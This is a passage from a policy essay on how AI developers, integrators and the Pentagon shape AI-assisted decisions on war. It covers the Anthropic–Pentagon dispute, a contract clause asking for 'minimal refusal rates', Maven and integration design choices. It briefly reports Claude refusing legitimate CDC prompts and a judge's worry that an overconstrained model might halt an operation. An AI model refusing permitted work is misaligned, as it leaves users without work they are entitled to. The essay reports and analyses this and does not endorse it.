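Concern for their reputation can also lead developers to limit military use. When the Pentagon turned against Anthropic in February 2026, tech workers supported the company and urged Amazon and Microsoft to take the same position. OpenAI added wording to its own Pentagon agreement within days of a public backlash. Still, such pressure has not kept companies out of military work. OpenAI prohibited military uses until 2024, and Google dropped its ban on weapons and surveillance work in 2025.

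A company that sets limits also risks losing the customer to a rival. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February 2026 that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised Anthropic's concerns. The remark appears in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which gives the fullest public account of the dispute. If one company's model declines to draft the case for a first strike, officials can try another company's. No public evidence shows that a developer has changed how its model discusses war in order to win a contract, though a disputed clause about refusals comes closest.

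### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes an updated OpenAI contract, numbered P00003. Under it, OpenAI would test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", which the contract defines as national security models that "have minimal refusal rates". The paperwork does not specify which requests the Pentagon had in mind.

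OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that the clause was ever in force. OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed it in a draft and agreed to remove it after the company rejected it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase is not in any active contract with OpenAI.

The document shows that the Pentagon asked for a model that rarely refuses, but it is unclear whether the document is a draft or the signed version. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received was labelled a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew that confirmation hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI. OpenAI and the government signed their agreement to version P00003 in a separate document dated 6 February, but the wording could have changed before they signed. The contract of 27 February has a section with the same heading, but the government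 redacted its text.

The phrase may have an ordinary explanation, because safeguards can block legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic helped to fix the problem. An intelligence analyst who asks how a country might hide a nuclear weapons programme could get similar refusals. Khlaaf, however, thinks the phrase probably means few safeguards or none.

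A refusal rate cannot show which reading is right, because it averages over all requests. Analysts ask thousands of routine questions about weapons, and hardly anyone asks a model to invent evidence for an invasion, so a model could have a very low refusal rate whether or not it refused to invent the evidence.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for Pentagon work allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and foreign intelligence analysis. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

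In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on the GenAI.mil platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law predated what AI now makes possible. On 9 January Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

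Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier on security grounds. Alternatively, the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later remarked that these threats treated Anthropic as both essential and a danger to national security.

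Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

That night OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. Bloomberg pointed out that this wording was weaker than Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons and close to existing Pentagon policy. Altman later called the deal "definitely rushed". The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after the announcement.

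Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Lin issued an injunction on 26 March that suspended the measures challenged there. The federal appeals court in Washington, which handles cases under the other law, declined on 8 April to suspend the second designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court's judges were reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

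In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no fair chance to respond, and had misused a law that Congress wrote to counter sabotage by hostile powers. She also cited an email in which Under Secretary Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, told Amodei "I think we are very close here" the day after Hegseth signed the designation.

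In September Michael nonetheless announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. Lin's ruling against the Pentagon had not covered the designation under the second law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Washington court upheld that designation by two votes to one on 25 September.

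Neither case is necessarily over. Anthropic asked the full Washington court on 13 October to reconsider, according to Reuters' *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding* (2026). The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would take the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. In California, the government appealed against the March injunction, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled. The government was expected to appeal against the August ruling too, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*.

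The penalty threatened far more of Anthropic's income than the original contract had offered. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a rival's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. After the September decision, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider dropping Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Any developer thinking of refusing the Pentagon now also has to weigh the risk to its civilian business.

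### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's case starts from the democratic argument that voters can remove a president who misuses force but not the head of an AI company. Hegseth accused Anthropic of wanting "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

There is also a practical argument, independent of politics, that commanders need to know the tools they plan around will work. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses. Judge Gregory Katsas made a similar point for the majority in Washington, warning that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail.

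Some of the military's critics also dislike company control. Khlaaf told The Intercept that it is worrying when private corporations make decisions in warfare that are ultimately a state's responsibility, including which safeguards should constrain it.

Amodei argued that Anthropic had seen how its product fails and should not have to supply it for work the product cannot do safely. He also argued that a use may be lawful only because legislators have not caught up with the technology. Anthropic did not claim a general right to supervise the military. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, said the company had never objected to a particular operation, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

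Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in Washington, did not think the law treats "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Lin thought the Pentagon may choose any vendor but may not punish one for its opinions. Neither judge argued that companies should set military policy.

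The Pentagon and Anthropic were closer on substance than their language suggested. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported that Pentagon spokesperson Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. The two sides disagreed about who could hold the Pentagon to that. Someone familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that the Pentagon had offered some of Anthropic's own wording, but that Anthropic thought officials could still set the restrictions aside when they judged it necessary.

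If both sides can read a company's limit on the use of its AI before they sign a contract, elected officials can still buy elsewhere, and the company has vetoed nothing. A limit that the company can invoke or waive during an operation is much harder to defend. Michael claimed that Anthropic proposed something like this in December 2025, when its leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

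The freedom to buy elsewhere also depends on having other suppliers, and only a handful of companies make leading models. If all of them adopted the same restriction, they would in effect be setting national policy, and the democratic objection would be far stronger than it was against Anthropic alone.

But a clause that permits any lawful use lets the government decide whether its own conduct is lawful. This matters especially for the decision to fight, because the law on striking first is unsettled. American presidents and Congress have long disagreed about who may authorise force. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* observes that governments routinely describe their programmes as lawful, and that Hegseth oversaw attacks in Iran, Venezuela and at sea without congressional authorisation. In practice, a lawful-use clause would keep a model out of planning for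 a war only if the government's lawyers thought the war illegal.

### Which limits affect a decision to go to war

The best-known limits that AI companies have set on military use hardly apply to advice about starting a war. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote theirs mainly to address surveillance and autonomous weapons. The model in the border example analyses foreign intelligence for a human reader, which Anthropic's terms expressly allowed.

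| Limit | Company | Bearing on a decision to go to war |
|---|---|---|
| No mass surveillance of Americans | Anthropic, OpenAI | None, since it protects people at home |
| No autonomous weapons | Anthropic, OpenAI (in different words) | Only where a weapon might start the fighting by itself |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | OpenAI | Could rule out software that orders an attack, but not software that advises a leader |
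| No use by Pentagon intelligence agencies without a contract change | OpenAI | Potentially large, because these agencies help to prepare assessments before a war |
| Lawful uses only | Standard Pentagon demand | Real in principle, but the government decides what is lawful |
| Refusals trained into the model | Any developer | Direct, because they affect which questions about force the model will answer |

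Altman announced the limit on intelligence agencies in March 2026, after critics complained that the OpenAI agreement left room for domestic spying. Read literally, the limit would also prevent some of the analysts who judge whether an adversary is about to attack from using OpenAI's models. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept that he did not believe the provision was in the contract, partly because it would hinder intelligence work on the war with Iran. Carson is not a neutral source, since he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds. OpenAI has not published the full contract, and by its own account a later amendment could lift the restriction.

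No developer is known to have asked for the limits that would matter most here, such as a ban on recommending whether to start a war or a requirement to tell leaders when a model wrote part of their briefing. That may be because such uses seemed remote in 2025. It may also be because a company that proposed such limits would be telling its customer how to advise a president, which invites the objection Hegseth raised.

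### What developers see after delivery

A developer may see very little once its model is running on a military network. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, alter a deployed model or switch it off. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and cloud providers test before approving it. Anthropic does not run or supervise those tests. The government version of Claude includes a safeguard that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the safeguard cannot block anything. The two restrictions that caused the dispute were therefore promises by the Pentagon that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce or check.

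A developer may not know whether the military used its tools in a particular strike. On the first day of the war with Iran, an American airstrike killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. Asked whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in the strike, Amodei told Bloomberg News that he did not know, according to The Intercept. The Wall Street Journal had already reported that US Central Command was using Claude to help identify targets in Iran.

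This strike took place within a war, so applying the example to decisions about starting one is an inference, though a fairly safe one. A summary that helped persuade a leader to attack leaves none of the public evidence that an airstrike does, such as a crater, a death toll and reporters asking questions. If Anthropic's chief executive could not find out about the school, the company is unlikely to learn that a phrase in a briefing influenced a president's decision to go to war.

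Asking how the military uses a model can also damage a developer's relationship with it, so a developer that wants to keep the customer now has a reason not to ask. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive once questioned a software vendor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei later assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection, and Michael identified nothing that Anthropic had done to interfere. Michael's memo recommending the designation still listed the episode as a sign of a hostile attitude.

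OpenAI may see more of how its models are used. It says that it keeps control of its safety systems, runs its models only in the cloud, and has employees with security clearances working alongside government staff. It is unclear how much those employees can observe in an organization with more than two million service members. Altman reportedly told staff that Hegseth would have the final say over how the Pentagon uses the contract.

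Developers control the model they hand over, and this also worried the government's lawyers. They eventually dropped the claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation and argued instead that the company might secretly alter a future version to reflect its own moral views. Lin found no evidence that it had done so or planned to. According to Huamani's Associated Press report *Judge* (2026), the lawyers also told her that models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. During the Washington hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

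That argument applies equally to other suppliers, because the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other such model. Replacing Anthropic with a more agreeable supplier therefore does not make the advice easier to check. Ordinary training choices can also tilt advice about force unnoticed, even when the developer has no hidden agenda. A developer can measure some of these leanings before delivery and tell the integrators about them. After delivery, it depends on the customer to report what went wrong.

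## What integrators do to fit a model into a decision process

A ministry that has bought a model still has to connect it to its own data, staff and briefings. Müller and colleagues present the following steps as best practice for integrators, not as a record of what any government has done. Political and military officials start from a problem they hope technology will solve. Users, developers and integrators agree on what to build, gather data with the help of the intelligence services, and test the model. The integrators then fit it into the decision process, train its users and maintain it, with a plan for switching it off.

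Each step involves technical choices that look minor, and some can change how a crisis appears to a leader without anyone intending it. Most of the evidence about these choices comes from planning and targeting, so it applies to the decision to fight only by analogy.

### Purpose and data

Müller and colleagues want integrators to ask first whether a language model belongs in the decision, since the existing process may be the best available. If the project goes ahead, someone has to write down the task. In the border example, the ministry might ask for a system that warns of attacks. Integrators would then tune it to catch attacks, which would slant every search the way a worried officer's question slants one. The officials who wrote the request were probably thinking about a gap in surveillance and had no view on how likely the head of government should consider war to be.

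Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco conclude in *Beyond Targeting* (2026) that connecting data is often harder than writing the software. They studied two systems the US military could build, one to resupply artillery with ammunition and one to plan air missions. Individual units keep much of the necessary information in spreadsheets and slides, and its owners hesitate to share it because others might misread it or find mistakes. In one example, two F-35s and two pilots are free to attack a target, but the software cannot tell whether the pilots are qualified to use the required missile unless someone asks the squadron. If integrators let the software treat a missing entry as a yes, it could show a leader a strike option that does not exist.

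The gaps are also uneven. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, US forces have become much better over two decades at sharing surveillance data quickly, but have made little progress with details such as ammunition stocks and repair parts. An integrator who starts with whatever data is easiest to connect could therefore give a leader hourly updates on the enemy's forces but outdated information on the leader's own, making the danger clearer than the difficulty of fighting.

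Secrecy creates other gaps. In GovCIO Media's *Military Leaders Say AI Needs Better Data to Reach the Battlefield*, Robert Shaffer, an intelligence official at US Space Command, calls adoption the toughest challenge, partly because AI has to run in the right "enclave", a closed-off part of a network, and still have access to the material it needs. A model on a network that holds intercepted radio messages but no diplomatic cables would miss an ambassador's report that the neighbour had announced an exercise, and nothing in the summary would show that the report was missing.

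Integrators also decide what metadata, such as origin and date, to keep with each document. RAND's *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence*, written for the US Air Force, stresses the need for correct metadata. If the dates are lost when documents are loaded, a model could combine last month's troop movements with today's and describe a build-up that never happened.

### The screen and the confidence label

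At a 2023 summit on military AI in The Hague, Jurriaan van Diggelen, a Dutch researcher on human-machine teaming, compared software that shows only the action it rates highest with software that shows several actions and their advantages and drawbacks. He thought that seeing several options helps users stay critical and catch mistakes, but warned that users may not have time for long explanations. *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock 2023) summarises the discussion, which mostly concerned targeting and offered expert opinion without experiments. The choice of display seems at least as important in decisions to go to war. An integrator might present a single strike plan simply because it fits on one page, but a leader who sees only that plan may just approve or reject it without comparing it with other options, such as waiting.

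Someone also has to decide how strong the evidence must be before a warning appears, a choice that confidence labels hide. Suppose a neighbour is preparing an attack on one day in 200. A sensitive setting catches 90% of those days but raises a false alarm on 5% of ordinary days. A strict setting catches only 60% but reduces false alarms to 0.5%.

| Setting | Real preparations caught | Share of warnings that are real |
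|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 90% | 0.0045 / 0.05425 ≈ 8% |
| Strict | 60% | 0.0030 / 0.007975 ≈ 38% |

The leader reads "attack warning" under both settings, but the warning is almost five times as likely to be right under the strict one. The strict setting also misses two in five real preparations, so either choice is defensible. Choosing between them means deciding how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed attack, which is a political judgement. There have been too few past attacks for integrators to fill in this table for a real adversary.

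### An early US Army experiment

Users' preferences also affect the design, as the US Army found in an experiment at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. The Army funded the experiment in fiscal year 2000, though it is often dated to 2003, when a journal article described it. *AI on the Battlefield* (Rasch, Kott and Forbus, 2002) reports that eight majors and lieutenant colonels tried a set of linked planning tools. An officer drew a course of action on a map and described it in structured sentences, and the software worked out a detailed timetable of tasks, including movements, supplies, likely losses and enemy reactions. Two groups of four planned a brigade operation, one by hand and one with the tools, and swapped methods the next day.

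The officers kept asking for "one, simple way" to enter their description and avoided the tool's richer options. Integrators have good reason to meet this request, because the officers are busy. But a simple form can leave no space for some of what an officer knows. For example, it may have boxes for unit, location and direction, but none where an analyst can record that they think the neighbour is bluffing.

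The officers also had trouble understanding the finished timetable, even though its format was familiar. Rasch and colleagues suggest that such a table works well as shorthand for one's own reasoning but poorly for presenting someone else's. This timetable was also unusually large. The officers changed only 10–15% of the entries, which the researchers took as a sign that they agreed with the rest. But the officers might also have left entries alone because they could not follow the plan, and the experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

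There is better evidence that the plans were good. They led to roughly the same estimates of time and losses as the manual ones, and independent judges in a separate experiment also found computer-made and manual plans comparable. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) later described the software's plans as being of "human-like quality". Even a good plan can contain an error, though, and the officers at Fort Leavenworth may not have been able to find it.

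Rasch and colleagues claimed no statistical validity for their results, and the task was planning a battle. The officers also did the most creative step, inventing the course of action, themselves. The researchers found no sign that the tools made plans less imaginative, which they attributed to the officers' freedom to draw whatever they liked. That explanation does not apply to software that proposes the options itself. Corbett's *AGAMOTTO* (2026) describes one such tool that the US Army is still developing, which would generate and evaluate tactical courses of action during live operations. *Accelerating Decision-Making* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that the Army's staff college has also tried language models in wargames that test courses of action.

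### Who sees the output, and when

Integrators help decide who in an organisation receives a model's output, and in what order. If an analyst receives a summary at four in the morning and the head of government reads it at eight, the analyst has time to check it against the original reports. If the software sends it to both at once, the leader gets it sooner, but the analyst, who is still expected to check it, has not had time to do so.

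At the Hague summit, Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law, said that people interact with decision-support software very differently depending on whether they have one, three or five hours to decide. Gregor Pavlin, a scientist at the defence company Thales, added that the type of output matters. When software detects objects in satellite images, its findings usually pass through several people who can catch errors. When it suggests actions, far fewer people are in a position to catch them. An integrator who puts both types of output through the same fast process therefore removes more protection from the recommendations than from the image analysis.

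Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that a faster process rarely improves operations much unless the organisation also changes who decides, who validates the output and how people oversee it. Integrators can speed up the software by themselves, but only senior officials can reassign those responsibilities. If they don't, staff have to follow the old rules in less time.

### Testing and training

Software companies often show two versions of a screen to large numbers of people and keep the one that works better. Müller and colleagues point out that this is largely useless when there are only a handful of powerful users, who change with each government. With so few users, even the clearest possible result could be due to chance. Suppose six senior officials are randomly assigned to two versions, three to each, and only the three who see version A misread the confidence label. If three of the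 six would have misread the label on any screen, random assignment would still put all three in the same group one time in ten.

Integrators can test with junior staff, who are easier to find. But a major in an exercise has hours to study the screen and does not carry a president's responsibility, so a label that majors understand may still mislead a president. In the magazine War on the Rocks, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) welcome the Pentagon's removal of obstacles to adopting AI, but question more broadly whether it can evaluate systems before deploying them.

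Training can affect judgement too. Instructors will encourage trust in a system if they demonstrate only its successes, and distrust if they dwell on one spectacular failure. RAND recommends that analysts learn the limits of a system's data so that they can anticipate its errors. At Fort Leavenworth, the officers had four hours of training, most of it on workarounds such as passing files between programs and avoiding crashes. A head of government will probably have less time, and integrators might reasonably use it to explain how to open the briefing and not when to disbelieve it.

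### Logs and updates

A log records what went into a model and what came out. Müller and colleagues note that developers supply practically no documentation with off-the-shelf language models, so integrators have to work out and record for themselves how the system behaves. In the border example, a sceptical leader might ask which reports lie behind the phrase "consistent with preparations for an attack". If the log kept only the finished paragraph, nobody could answer, and the leader would have to accept or ignore the phrase as it stood. The leader could ask the model for its reasons, but its explanation may not match how it reached the answer. Müller and colleagues therefore suggest a separate system that checks the model's output against established military, political and legal doctrine.

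Updating a model during a crisis can make the situation appear to worsen when the evidence hasn't changed. For example, a model might describe troop movements as "possible preparations for an attack" on Monday. If integrators install a new version overnight, it might describe the same evidence as "likely preparations" on Tuesday, and the head of government could conclude that the crisis is getting worse. Integrators could prevent this by running both versions on the same reports before switching, or by allowing no updates during a crisis, though a freeze would also leave any known faults uncorrected. If the model runs online, integrators may not learn of an update until the wording changes.

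### Between developers and users

Müller and colleagues say that integrators are in a "sandwich position" because they have to understand both developers and users. There is hardly any training for the role, and many integrators rank far below the system's users. A junior integrator who thinks a minister is misreading a label may say nothing. One who speaks up can be overruled, and ministers or generals can dismiss an outside consultant altogether.

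Müller and colleagues illustrate how political will can override expertise with the US Congress's purchase of Abrams tanks that the Army did not want. The comparison probably understates the problem, because a contractor on a temporary contract, working on a secret system, has no equivalent of the generals who could argue the Army's case in public. But they base their account of integrators' silence on how hierarchies usually work, and they offer no study of integrators who advised on a decision to go to war.

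Integrators also have their own interests. A team with a fixed delivery date will be tempted to shorten testing, which comes late in the project. A contractor who hopes for renewal needs satisfied users, and users tend to like simple screens and firm answers. Managers can count logins but not the caveats that a minister failed to notice. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say a system has little chance of adoption unless it supports a command's existing procedures. This gives integrators a reason to copy an old briefing form even if it has no place to state uncertainty. The Pentagon's push for speed, most visible with Maven, adds to these pressures. Suppliers may add to them too. The Brennan Center, a US policy institute, documents the technology industry's push for more military AI and the growing share of spending that goes to a few firms. An integrator employed by one of those firms would find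 it awkward to recommend against using its product.

In an earlier version of their article, Müller and colleagues observe that people usually attribute failures to "design faults" or "user error", which leaves integrators out. Being overlooked denies them recognition, but it also protects them from blame when one of their choices goes wrong.

Integrators have some power, because few people have the necessary skills and a government cannot install such a system properly without them. A team could refuse to connect a model until the ministry agreed to a log or a second reader. Müller and colleagues leave open whether integrators should use this power to change how decisions on force are made. Insisting on a log seems easy to defend, because the same people still make the decision. An integrator who set the warning threshold high to make war less likely would be open to the same democratic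 objection as an AI company that tried to direct military policy, and would be much harder to notice.

### Midway and the Signal chat

Müller and colleagues use two cases without AI to show how users can undermine a technology. In one, from 1942, American codebreakers suspected that "AF" in Japanese naval messages meant Midway, an island in the Pacific. The Americans broadcast a false report that Midway was short of water. The Japanese then reported in code that AF was short of water, which confirmed the target of their coming attack. Müller and colleagues think better user education might have prevented this by leading to more varied codewords.

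The Americans could learn from the reply only because they could already read much of the message around the codeword, so the code had failed as well as its users. Midway can illustrate the claim that careless use defeats good tools, but it can't support a claim about AI advice. The aftermath is more instructive, because a year later the Japanese still trusted their codes enough to transmit the full flight itinerary of Admiral Yamamoto, their commander, and the Americans shot down his plane. Users can in principle detect that a code is broken, but the Japanese did not act in time.

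The other case concerns leaders themselves. On 15 March 2025, about two hours before US forces struck the Houthis in Yemen, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent launch and strike times to a group chat on Signal, a commercial messaging app. The national security adviser had mistakenly invited a journalist to the group. Müller and colleagues trace the error to a wrong number that an iPhone's contact suggestion had saved. They argue that well-trained integrators would have spotted such risks if anyone had involved them in choosing the app.

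The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that Hegseth was in a secure room at home that day, with several approved ways to reach colleagues and an aide whose job was to connect them. Hegseth still used a personal phone, which broke Pentagon rules. It is not clear that better integration of the approved equipment would have prevented this.

The chat also shows how information becomes outdated outside official channels. The strike times Hegseth shared came from an email sent the previous evening. About an hour before the strikes, Central Command emailed his office revised times that differed from those in the chat. Some messages were later deleted automatically, so the investigators had to rely partly on the transcript published by The Atlantic.

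Hegseth maintained that the message contained nothing that would endanger troops and that a defence secretary may decide what is classified. The watchdog agreed that he had that authority but found that the message had put the mission at risk. Hegseth's spokesman called the report a "TOTAL exoneration", but Defense One (2025) disputed this, pointing to the rules that had been broken. Eight officials also told investigators that Hegseth had created several Signal groups in which participants allegedly discussed official business, according to News From The States.

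Less senior staff have done similar things, sometimes with better reason. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (2025) reviewed seven earlier investigations. At the start of the pandemic, for example, some staff used unauthorised video apps because their organisations were not ready for remote work. The Office recommended approved tools that meet people's needs, and special training for political appointees, generals and senior civilians. Better tools would help staff who have nothing suitable, but would do less to change the behaviour of a leader who prefers a phone even when a secure line is available.

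The Signal case therefore supports the claim that some leaders will bypass an approved system even when it works and the subject is a military attack. Some would probably use a public chatbot in the same way, because it offers the same convenience. But Signal only carried messages between people, so the case is not evidence of how AI advice affects a leader's judgement. It is also only partly about the decision to resort to force. The officials discussed both policy and plans in the chat, but Hegseth sent the strike times after the mission was approved.

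Müller and colleagues expect powerful users to bypass an AI system that is too restrictive or complicated. These users might also secretly use a public version because the official one comes from a foreign supplier and using it would look bad to voters. Integrators therefore face a trade-off, because each warning, log or second reader they add makes the official system safer but slightly more tedious to use. A leader who abandons it for a public chatbot loses all of those protections.

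## The Maven Smart System and fast integration in the US military

Müller and colleagues recommend careful integration, which takes time, but in 2026 the Pentagon set out to integrate AI quickly. The main example is Palantir's Maven Smart System. Most public evidence about Maven comes from the 2026 war with Iran, which President Trump had already ordered, so this evidence concerns the conduct of war. It is relevant to the decision to fight only where the same software, staff or rules would also serve a leader who has not yet decided.

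### From sensors to the commander's screen

Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to cope with drone video. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in a *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that analysts at the time spent sixteen-hour days watching the video for small signs of a threat. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, is the fullest public description of the system that grew out of the project.

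In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources of data, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has grown a lot since. The platform takes in drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and documents. Routine reports from troops are being added. According to DefenseScoop's *Maven Smart System* page, the Marine Corps now requires the use of a new app for situation reports, and the app will run inside Maven.

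Computer-vision models search the images and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. An analyst confirms or corrects the label. When a user selects the target, the software proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, taking account of time, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the project, said staff used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

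Language models came later, through a Palantir layer called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. Staff can use it to query documents they have uploaded, build assistants for particular jobs, and ask about the battlefield in ordinary language. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, said the models can find patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections, help analysts interpret an adversary's intent, and help develop courses of action.

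In the border example, the vision model would count the vehicles and the language model would write that they are "consistent with preparations for an attack". An analyst can check the count against the image, but cannot check the neighbour's intentions that way. CSIS based part of its account on Palantir's own documents and demonstrations, one of which showed features the company was still planning, so the account is a better guide to what Maven offers than to how well the features work.

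Some of Maven's output may now reach commanders without an analyst checking it. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who led the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that by June 2026 Maven would begin sending "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence to commands, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. He added that the agency wanted to use it "for everything, not just targeting".

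The closest public link between Maven and the resort to force is a line in Stanley's statement that describes the platform as a "single-pane-of-glass" for decision-makers from the front-line operator up to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the President. A shared screen might help a leader by letting them read the reports behind a summary, but it could also show everyone an analyst's mistake before anybody has questioned it. Stanley did not say what Trump saw on the platform, or whether he saw any of it before ordering the war.

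### Who does what

Several organisations divide the work, and some of them belong to more than one of the three groups.

| Organisation | Part in Maven | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, later OpenAI, xAI and Google | Supply the language models | Developers |
| Palantir | Builds the platform and connects models and data to it | Developer and integrator |
| Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office | Oversees the programme for the Pentagon | Integrator |
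| US Army | Manages the contracts | Integrator |
| Combatant commands | Use the platform and adapt it to their own procedures | Users and integrators |

Until March 2026 the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office shared responsibility for Maven with the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produced the computer-vision models. On 9 March Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the office to take full responsibility within 30 days. He also ordered that Maven become a "program of record", a permanent item in the Pentagon's budget, by the end of September. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), Feinberg expected the new status to bring stable funding. ArcaMax reported that he also promised rigorous testing standards and clear lines of accountability for Maven's performance.

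Accountability could be hard to establish, because the commands modify the systems they receive. European Command and Stanley's office adapted Maven into their own version, the Decision Advantage Environment. They are now developing AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, for the same headquarters. One Palantir tool lets staff build functions on top of a language model without writing code. An intelligence officer who used it to make an assistant that summarises border reports would be doing an integrator's work, perhaps without thinking of it that way. If the summaries were too alarming, the fault could lie in the model, Palantir's software, the officer's instructions or the data, and no single organisation sees all four.

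### How far it has spread

In 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract to take Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). Every combatant command now uses it. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, said in September 2026 that the number of users had risen from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Stanley said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

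Mazol linked the growth to the war with Iran. But Maven had a little over 20,000 users in May 2025, so the number of users grew by a factor of about 2.5 in the eight months before January and only about doubled in the eight months after. The war may have sustained the growth more than it caused it. Stanley told Congress in May that users had increased fourfold, to over 50,000. Those figures cannot cover the same people and months as Mazol's count, and Stanley may have meant users in the Middle East.

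People often confuse Maven with GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general chatbot service, which handles unclassified material and had over 1.2 million users by May. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported the arrival of two more models on GenAI.mil in August, which had no bearing on what runs inside Maven.

Training on Maven has lagged behind access to it. In the U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*, Mike Clowser, who leads the Army's training plan for Maven, said the system was reaching units so quickly that the Army had to speed up training too. The Army held a week of lessons for instructors that ended on 27 February, the day before the war began, and its senior instructors were still developing a standard eight-hour course for operators. A course that short can teach operators to use the software,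 but it leaves little time to teach them when to doubt a confidently worded summary.

### The campaign against Iran

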